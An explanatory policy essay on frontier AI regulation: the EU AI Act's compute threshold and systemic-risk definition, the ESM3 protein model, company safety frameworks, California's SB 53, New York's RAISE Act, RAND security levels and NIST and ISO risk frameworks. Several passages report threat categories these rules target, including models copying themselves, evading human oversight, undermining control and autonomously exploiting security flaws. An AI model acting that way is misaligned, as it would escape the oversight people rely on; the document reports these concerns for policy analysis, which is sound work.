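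The total harm can still rise. If the older model gives a million answers at a 40% error rate, 400,000 are false. If the newer one gives 100 million at 29%, 29 million are false. But the difference comes from the number of users, not the model's capabilities, so it is doubtful that the harm is "specific" to those capabilities.

Hacker and colleagues see one narrow way to bring hallucinations within the definition. A more capable model may write false answers more convincingly and support them with plausible sources, so people act on them more often. Whether this outweighs the lower error rate depends on the situation. The Act's high-risk duties cover hallucinations in listed uses such as recruitment, but most everyday chatbots are outside the list. The Digital Services Act applies when a very large platform or search engine integrates a language model whose false answers distort an election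 or damage someone's reputation.

Under the researchers' framework, an isolated falsehood is not systemic, however serious. They mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT wrongly linked to the murder of children. Hallucinations become systemic when there are so many that people stop trusting shared sources of information.

The framework handles this case better than the Act does, but it doesn't help a regulator with limited staff decide which risks to deal with first. Hacker and colleagues apply it to hallucinations, large-scale discrimination and environmental damage, and all three qualify. They also think environmental damage meets the Act's definition, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. Oddly, the Act's definition may therefore fit a model's electricity consumption better than its false answers.

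### A protein model below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of three models for designing proteins, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can compare thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. EvolutionaryScale, the company that developed ESM3, has released an open version of the smallest model for download and provides the larger two through an online service with safety filters.

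Such tools can speed up work on vaccines and other treatments. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the tools might also help someone develop a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Modest help with several steps adds up because an attacker has to complete them all. If each step had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed once in 128 attempts. Raising the chance to 60% for four of the steps would make that about once in 62.

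Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps by their own judgement and ran no experiments. Their model also barely covers how hard it is to obtain materials, use a laboratory and avoid detection. They cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. The danger from ESM3 is therefore uncertain, and a compulsory risk assessment is one way to find out more. The Act requires one from providers of models with systemic risk, but ESM3 probably falls outside that category.

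Its training compute is too low for the presumption. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, about a tenth of the threshold, but this looks like a mistake. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion training tokens they report, the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. For the version with 98 billion parameters it gives 4.5 × 10^23, so the published figure is probably for that version. If so, the open version is some 1,500 times below the threshold. Ranking by compute would then make the version that anyone can download, without filters, seem by far the least worrying of the three. The larger versions probably perform better on hard tasks, but their provider can refuse a suspicious customer.

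ESM3 also may not qualify as a general-purpose model. It generates proteins, whereas the European Commission's guidelines say that a general-purpose model would normally generate language, images or video. The Commission chose language because models can use it "to communicate, store knowledge, and reason". The guidelines also include a model trained specifically for "physical systems" among their examples of models outside the law's scope.

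Qureshi and colleagues argue that the European Commission could designate ESM3 anyway. The Act requires "significant generality" but does not specify whether a model can be general within one field, and ESM3 performs many distinct tasks within biology. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has more than the one billion parameters that a recital treats as a sign of generality. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, gives "biological sequences" as an example of a model's inputs and outputs (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The legislators clearly had biology in mind, though they may have been thinking of language models that can also read genetic data.

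A second obstacle is that the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 is excellent at designing proteins but cannot do most of what a leading chatbot does. The Commission could argue that equivalence in one dangerous field is enough, but a provider might well challenge that in court.

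Qureshi and colleagues suggest designating ESM3 and revising the guidelines, which the Commission can do alone. They also consider an amendment that would let the Commission designate a dangerous model even if it isn't general-purpose. The amendment would take longer but is the cleaner solution, because a biological model's danger doesn't depend on whether it can also do unrelated tasks.

### Capability that the count misses

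Developers can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. In distillation, for example, a small "student" model learns from answers produced by a larger "teacher" model. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) report in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that distillation has become common practice and that many people consider it central to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, among others.

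If the model with 405 billion parameters from the previous section generates a trillion tokens of answers, at about two operations per parameter for each token, it uses 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on those answers takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The Act requires the developer to count both, because the answers are synthetic data, but the total is still less than a tenth of the threshold. Training the larger model took nearly four times the threshold.

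The student model's legal status depends on who trains it. As Meyers and colleagues explain, the European Commission's guidelines treat a distilled version as part of the original model if the original provider makes it, but not if another company does. The providers of two students with identical abilities could therefore have different duties. Meyers and colleagues expect a student to inherit risks from its teacher, though how many would need testing in each case.

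Developers can also use more compute when a model is running. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 7 × 10^13 operations to write 500 tokens. If it first works through a problem in 50,000 tokens, it needs about 100 times as many operations and may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because running-time compute and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training based on trial and error, have both grown in importance. The EU threshold is sounder than pre-training compute alone because it counts all training before release, including reinforcement learning, but it still leaves out the compute that a model uses to answer questions.

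Better algorithms have a similar effect. If new methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model after three years with about 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. The new model would fall below the threshold unless the European Commission lowered it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. At that pace, a threshold that matched the leading models in December 2023 would have to be 64 times higher to match them in December 2026. The Future Society counted two models above the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, while Carey reports about 25 in 2025. Many of these cannot be among "the most advanced". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.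 At the same pace, the compute used for leading models would also grow tenfold in about 20 months.

### How well the defences hold up

A regulator that wants to act before a model's release has few alternatives to compute, which a developer can estimate in advance. According to Recital 111, people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. Large training runs also need many chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders have some chance of detecting them.

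There are also good reasons to expect capability to be connected with risk. Among language models, more training compute has generally meant better performance. As Meyers and colleagues summarise the rest of the argument, a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal, and people will probably use it more widely and rely on it more. A numerical threshold is also predictable for companies, and it spares small developers, few of whom can afford 10^25 FLOP.

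Defenders add that the threshold is only a first filter. The provider of a model above it can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. According to the Commission, a provider may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones or that it poses no systemic risk for other reasons. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can operate. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

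But the filter has immediate legal effects. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that successfully contests the classification is free of the extra duties only once it learns of the decision. If the challenge fails, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. The provider has to prove its case, and Article 52 describes success as exceptional. Meyers and colleagues infer from this imbalance that the legislators worried more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one.

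The objection that compute is an imperfect test is weak on its own, because any early test would be imperfect too. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a measure that does not depend on the technology and is harder to manipulate. This measure would work well for a chatbot that has been in service for a year, but a new model has no users before its release, and nobody can reliably count the copies of a model that people can download freely. User numbers would make a good second test, which is roughly their role in Annex XIII.

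Distillation and running-time compute are more serious problems. Case-by-case designation can handle a few powerful small models, but if such models become common, the exceptions will outnumber the cases that the threshold decides correctly. Meyers and colleagues are fairly unconcerned because they expect the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to rely less on the threshold as it gains experience, since the number of providers should remain manageable.

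No threshold for individual models would have revealed the risk in the example of the five employers, because that risk comes from many companies depending on the same model. To detect it, regulators would need to know who uses which model and which faults appear in several products at once.

The definition of systemic risk is the hardest part to defend. Suppose 50,000 European businesses use an ageing model with modest capabilities. Article 51 allows the European Commission to designate a model because of its "impact", and that impact would be presumed large under Annex XIII. But if the model must also meet the definition in Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to capabilities that this model lacks. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the conflict authoritatively.

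Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk by the harm and its ability to spread, and set out separately which models are subject to the extra duties. They accept that compute could help determine which models have those duties, because legislators may reasonably want to spare small companies or focus on the most likely sources of danger. This change would keep nearly every practical advantage that the compute threshold's defenders claim for it, and the Act would no longer imply that models below the threshold cannot pose systemic risk.

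### Four terms for capable AI

The terms "general-purpose AI", "frontier model", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" measure different things, though public debate often treats them as near-synonyms or as levels on a single scale.

| Term | Standard of comparison | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | The range of tasks | A model or system that can do many different things, well enough to be useful |
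| Frontier model | Other models of the same period | A model at or near the highest general capability of its time |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Human beings | AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary |
| Superintelligence | The most capable human beings | AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field |

Most general-purpose models are years behind the frontier. Conversely, ESM3 is among the leading models for protein design but probably isn't general-purpose in the EU's sense. Readers also confuse general-purpose AI with AGI because the names are similar. The EU's chapter on general-purpose models applies to ordinary commercial products and has no special tier for human-level AI.

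A model can also lose its frontier status without changing. Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose models and systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The AI Act's wording is stricter, because high-impact capabilities must "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. A model eight months behind the leader could meet Brundage and colleagues' definition but not the Act's, although it would probably exceed the Act's compute threshold.

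Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition excludes some specialised systems that have dangerous abilities but poor general scores, and they suggest separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk. None of the four terms describes a level of harm, so a law that uses one of them as a risk tier needs a further argument. The AI Act makes this kind of argument only briefly, in its recital.

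The United States government has made the vocabulary more confusing. On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. The new name so covers everything the old one did, including simple systems that are not superintelligent. Voluntary commitments signed the same day are titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

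The order's use of the name "Super Intelligence" has no documented link to any white paper. Researchers had used "superintelligence" for decades to mean AI far beyond human ability, but the order gives the term a different meaning. A company that reads "Super Intelligence" in a federal document now has to check the legal definition to tell whether a rule covers only the most powerful models or also simpler systems such as its spam filter.

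## How did company danger levels and legislation shape each other?

AI companies supplied much of the form of the newest AI laws, but less of the content. In 2023 Anthropic promised stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies. California and New York later required large developers to publish such a policy, and the EU's voluntary code of practice also asks for one. However, companies and governments were already discussing the dangers listed in the laws before Anthropic's policy appeared. The two state laws also set far lower thresholds for deaths and damage than the companies did.

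### Biosafety levels for AI

In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the four biosafety levels used by laboratories in the United States. These range from level 1, where staff handle harmless microbes on an open bench, to level 4, where they study viruses such as Ebola under maximum containment. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model reached ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

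Anthropic acknowledged that the analogy had a weakness, because the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. Laboratories also try to keep pathogens in, while AI companies sell access to their models, so each ASL had one set of measures against theft or escape and another against misuse by customers.

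Biologists sort pathogens into risk groups by danger and laboratories into biosafety levels by precautions. The two often match, but hospital laboratories can test blood for HIV at level 2 although the virus belongs to risk group 3. Anthropic at first used a single scale, its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for both a model's capabilities and the precautions they required. It explained in a footnote that an ASL was primarily a set of safeguards, but in the main text it defined "an ASL-3 model" by what the model could do.

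In October 2024 Anthropic narrowed "ASL" (AI Safety Level) to mean only the safeguards, and used "capability thresholds" to determine when a model needed them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It then needs ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model that can replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic needs only the ASL-3 protection against theft, plus a written argument that it will not cause harm by pursuing the wrong goals.

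A February 2026 rewrite further narrowed the meaning of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ASLs describe only the safeguards that Anthropic already uses for existing models. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety.

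### Capability, danger or safeguard?

OpenAI's levels changed meaning too. Its first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) graded each model's risk from low to critical, both before and after safeguards, so better safeguards could lower a model's score. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), grades capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a High capability as one that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new ones. Safeguards no longer affect a model's level, but OpenAI must have them in place before it releases a model with High capability.

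Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The third version, published in September 2025, sets them for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also discusses models that might undermine human control.

| Policy | Levels | What they label |
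|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | ASL-1 upwards | Safeguards, and informally the models that need them |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | ASL-2 upwards | Safeguards, with separate thresholds for capabilities |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | ASLs for existing models only | Safeguards already in use |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Low, medium, high, critical | Danger, before and after safeguards |
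| OpenAI, 2025 | High, Critical | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability levels | Capability that would be dangerous without safeguards |

In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at its top level, Critical, for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 framework had not specified the response to a Critical capability. Like Anthropic with ASL-4, OpenAI therefore had to settle the safeguards when the model was already close to that level. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring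 had a compute overhead of about 20%.

Some capabilities are also hard to turn into a threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI probably doubles the pace of progress. If developers normally triple both their compute and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, a ninefold gain, then doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised this test in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the result depends on the whole field as well as on the model, because a model that greatly speeds up research does not meet the doubling test if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace constant.

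### The promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped this unilateral promise on 24 February 2026. It argued mainly that overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace.

Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds had been "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported similar trouble assessing whether its models could do AI research. It judged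 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but found the assessment more subjective than it would have liked.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety. If all its serious competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. It says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

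In 2023 Anthropic wrote that dangerous models from other companies would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous, but its 2026 policy allows the company to justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk others already impose. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive defended the decision by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but a commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the old text read as unconditional and that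 Anthropic could have included a condition about competitors from the start. The commenter is right about the 2023 text, which contains no such condition.

California's frontier model law had taken effect eight weeks earlier, and it did not prevent the change. It requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks but lets them rewrite the frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons.

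### Where the shared list of dangers came from

The dangers that recur in company policies and laws are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies had already agreed on a similar list with the White House in July 2023. They promised to test their models for biological, chemical and radiological risks, for cyber capabilities and for the ability to copy themselves. Anthropic published its policy two months later and noted that many of its ASL-2 measures overlapped with these promises. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then used CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control to define the models it covered.

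The idea of a policy with thresholds came from outside the companies. Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, with first suggesting responsible scaling policies. The center's evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became the independent organisation METR, advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy and helped develop the tests for self-replication, so its link to the ASLs is well documented.

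In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks of this type. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise spread the form of the policies more than the list of risks, because companies could decide which severe risks to cover. A separate statement by the ministers in Seoul mentioned chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. Anthropic's 2025 policy lists the Seoul commitments among the things it helps to satisfy.

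The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, turned these voluntary frameworks into a way of complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework, define risk tiers and explain which level of risk they accept. They must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who led the July 2023 paper that suggested a compute threshold, was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

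The inclusion of harmful manipulation in the Code's list is evidence that companies did not dictate the list. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework two months after, so the regulator may have influenced the company, though only the timing supports this.

The laws also kept dangers that companies had made less prominent. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all cover nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic's current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research. "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) was a standard term in defence and arms control long before AI companies used it, so legislators could have known it without reading company policies.

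By late 2025, rules that had borrowed from company safety policies were being used to draft new ones. METR (2025) published a template for companies that need a safety framework. The template drew mainly on the EU Code, and secondarily on SB 53 and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of existing company policies. METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

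The companies' influence is easy to overstate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This claim is plausible for the two state laws and the EU Code, but the AI Act's negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published a framework. Anthropic makes the more modest claim that the principles behind the voluntary policies "helped to inform" the state laws and the EU Code.

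### Fifty deaths or thousands

The company policies and the laws use similar terms for very different amounts of harm.

| Text | Term | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No threshold |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No threshold |
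| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | More than 10^26 operations |

Even if "thousands" means only 1,000, California's figure for deaths is a twentieth of Anthropic's, and its figure for damage is at most a hundredth. A company writing its own definition into law would be very unlikely to choose these numbers. Anthropic's 2026 policy moves further from them by giving no figures and describing catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats". In a footnote, it leaves the definition in SB 53 to a separate compliance document.

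California's definition covers only harm from a single incident of a listed kind. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed an attack itself and used a model only as an adviser, that part of the definition would not apply, regardless of the death toll. Anthropic's original definition of misuse did not exclude such attacks.

SB 53 probably took its compute threshold from the Biden order. Both texts refer to 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and SB 53 lists the order's three dangers in the same sequence. The matching wording is better evidence of borrowing from the order than from a company policy. SB 53 also uses the term "foundation model", which Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, trace from Stanford University, where researchers coined it in 2021, to federal bills and SB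 53. They found that legislative staff often reuse whole definitions with little awareness of the assumptions that come with them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced most of its definitions with California's.

The laws have also changed what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. According to this document, the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the new document defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. If so, OpenAI has applied California's numbers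 to the EU's category, which has no numerical thresholds of its own.

### RAND's security levels

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels (SLs) for protecting weights, according to the attackers that each should stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs
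- **SL2:** professional criminals looking for easy targets
- **SL3:** cybercrime gangs and insiders
- **SL4:** ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of those agencies

These levels describe safeguards, so a company still has to decide which models need which level. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for its weapons and cyber thresholds and SL3 or SL4 for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace rare weapons experts or fully automate research, but it does not promise to do so on its own. It also quotes RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible".

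ASL-3 and SL3 are easy to confuse, but they differ on insiders. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger came from many people using an unguarded one, which was more likely to happen if someone found a general way around the safeguards. This may be correct, but it means a model with ASL-3 security does not necessarily meet SL3.

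The third draft of the EU Code, in March 2025, set RAND's SL3 as the minimum security goal. The final text dropped the reference to RAND and lets companies write their own goal, which must cover threats from insiders and from outsiders who do not work for a state. Most of SL3's substance therefore survived, but outside observers lost a common scale for comparing companies.

### The California report

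In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill on AI safety, and asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended more transparency from developers, whistleblower protections, assessments by outside experts, and a system for reporting incidents.

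Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a smaller bill, mainly on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the expert group's final report, he added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The statute's opening findings mention the group. This mention and the timing make this one of the best-documented links between a policy paper and an AI law.

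The legislature did not follow all of the experts' advice. It removed a planned duty to hire outside auditors, although the experts had favoured independent assessment. The report also advised against relying on general measures of company size, but SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The experts accepted a compute threshold as a first filter but wanted regulators to combine it with other measures.

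The report was not a fully independent check on the companies. The final version said that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft, and part of that evidence came from the developers' own tests. Li also ran an AI start-up and had publicly opposed SB 1047.

### Expertise or capture?

Legislators had few sources of experience other than companies and evaluators such as METR, which had been testing models for dangerous abilities since 2023. Hardly any public authority could do this testing. The findings in SB 53 state that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. On this reading, California extended an existing practice to developers that had been less open.

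SB 53 defines a catastrophe but lets each company choose the capability thresholds at which it must act, so a developer that sets them high can take fewer precautions and still comply. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which largely required what the company was already doing. This doesn't prove that Anthropic wrote the bill, but it suggests that the new duties added little work for the firms that had helped to invent them.

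The expertise was also less settled than it seemed when legislators adopted the threshold-based framework, and the framework's best-known users soon began to consider approaches beyond it. Five months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic reported that its own thresholds were too ambiguous to build agreement about the risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured arguments about safety before training continues.

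Researchers have tried to measure corporate influence on AI rules more generally. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 ways companies can bend regulation to their interests, from lobbying to direct involvement in rulemaking. They found 249 instances of these in 100 news articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

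The choice of articles had a large effect on the results. Of the 100 articles, 25 had been shared by researchers in a private forum and 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The final count uses the judgements they agreed on after discussing their differences.

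Birhane and colleagues also count disregard for existing law as a mechanism of capture, though a company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm without influencing any legislator. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. The Reuters sample ends in March 2025, before the California report, the final EU Code and the passage of either state law, so it cannot show how companies influenced the final texts.

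Birhane and colleagues, citing an article by other critics, write that successive drafts of the EU Code became weaker until protections for human rights were optional. The loss of the SL3 minimum fits that description, but the addition of harmful manipulation to the compulsory list does not, because at least one leading company had just dropped the subject from its own framework.

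## Whose risk do standards and consultancy frameworks measure?

Most international standards and consultancy frameworks start with the risks to an organisation that builds or uses AI, whereas the AI Act deals with the risks to other people. The two overlap when a company has to pay for the harm it causes, but a serious harm may pose little risk to the company if the people affected never find out. European standards bodies have therefore had to write new standards for the Act, and the main one on risk is still a draft. Consultancies' frameworks share many categories with the Act, but most of these seem to come from laws, public guidelines and standards.

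### A small risk for the employer

ISO 31000, the general ISO guide to managing risk, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad, so a chance of unexpectedly high sales counts as a risk. The AI Act instead uses Guide 51's definition of risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, distinguishes "organisational" and "product safety" approaches to AI risk. From a company's internal point of view, the harm from AI is financial, reputational and legal. The same event can also damage the health, safety or rights of people outside the company, and the two kinds of harm may not be similar in size.

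Suppose an employer uses the recruitment chatbot from earlier sections, and 2,000 qualified women apply each year. Because of a bias in the training data, the chatbot rejects 10% of these women when it would have accepted them if they were men. As a result, 200 women miss out on an interview each year. If one interview in ten leads to a job, 20 of them also miss out on a job.

The employer hardly notices, because it fills every vacancy with other qualified people. It might lose a lawsuit, but rejected applicants rarely learn why a computer turned them down. If the employer has a 2% chance each year of losing a case that costs €500,000, its expected loss is €10,000 a year. A less biased product would cost an extra €50,000 a year, so a risk manager who considers only the employer's finances will keep the biased one.

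ISO 31000 allows an organisation to make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and the bias then becomes a large risk under that definition too. But the applicants' protection depends on which objectives the employer chooses and on how likely the applicants are to discover the bias. If that likelihood halves, the employer's expected loss also halves, while the applicants lose just as many interviews.

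Fines can bring the two risks closer together. A 2% chance of a €5 million fine, well within the AI Act's limits, would add €100,000 to the employer's expected loss and make the better product worth buying. This works only if the authorities find enough violations for employers to take the threat seriously.

### Three frameworks for organisations

ISO and IEC published two standards on managing AI in 2023. OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894)* (2026) describes one of them as guidance for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. The standard follows the steps of ISO 31000. According to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), an organisation sets its scope and risk criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, decides how to treat them, and monitors the results. The criteria determine much of what follows.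 If an employer's only criterion is cost to itself, it can follow every later step carefully and still conclude that a €10,000 risk needs no treatment.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. ISO and IEC designed it to fit with their widely used standards for quality and information security, as iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* explains. It also requires the company to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society. An outside body can certify the management system, but the certificate covers the company's procedures and does not prove that any particular product is safe. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, misleadingly describe ISO/IEC 23894 as certifiable too, although it contains guidance rather than requirements.

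The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had told it to write, in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Under "govern", an organisation assigns responsibility for AI risk. Under "map", it works out where a system will operate and whom it may affect. Under "measure", it uses tests and other evidence to assess the risks, and under "manage", it decides how to deal with them.

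NIST defines risk by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, so its definition resembles the AI Act's more than ISO 31000's. Leone de Castris nevertheless groups NIST's framework with the organisational approaches, and Kaminski classes it as enterprise risk management. They are right about who makes the decisions, but the framework lists harm to people and ecosystems alongside harm to organisations. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The employer could map the bias as a harm to women, measure it accurately and then choose to accept it. No federal law would penalise the employer for departing from the framework, though some US states reward companies that use it.

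In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), as President Biden's 2023 executive order required. The profile has twelve categories of risk. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since NIST does not assign each category to one group of victims.

| NIST category | What it covers | Who mainly bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | The public |
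| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence | Users and people who depend on them |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, or advice on self-harm | Users and targeted groups |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data | People in the data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy and other resources used by computers | The public |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Unequal treatment, or outputs that are too uniform | Disadvantaged groups |
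| Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust in AI, or unjustified distrust of it | Users and people who depend on them |
| Information integrity | Large-scale disinformation | The public |
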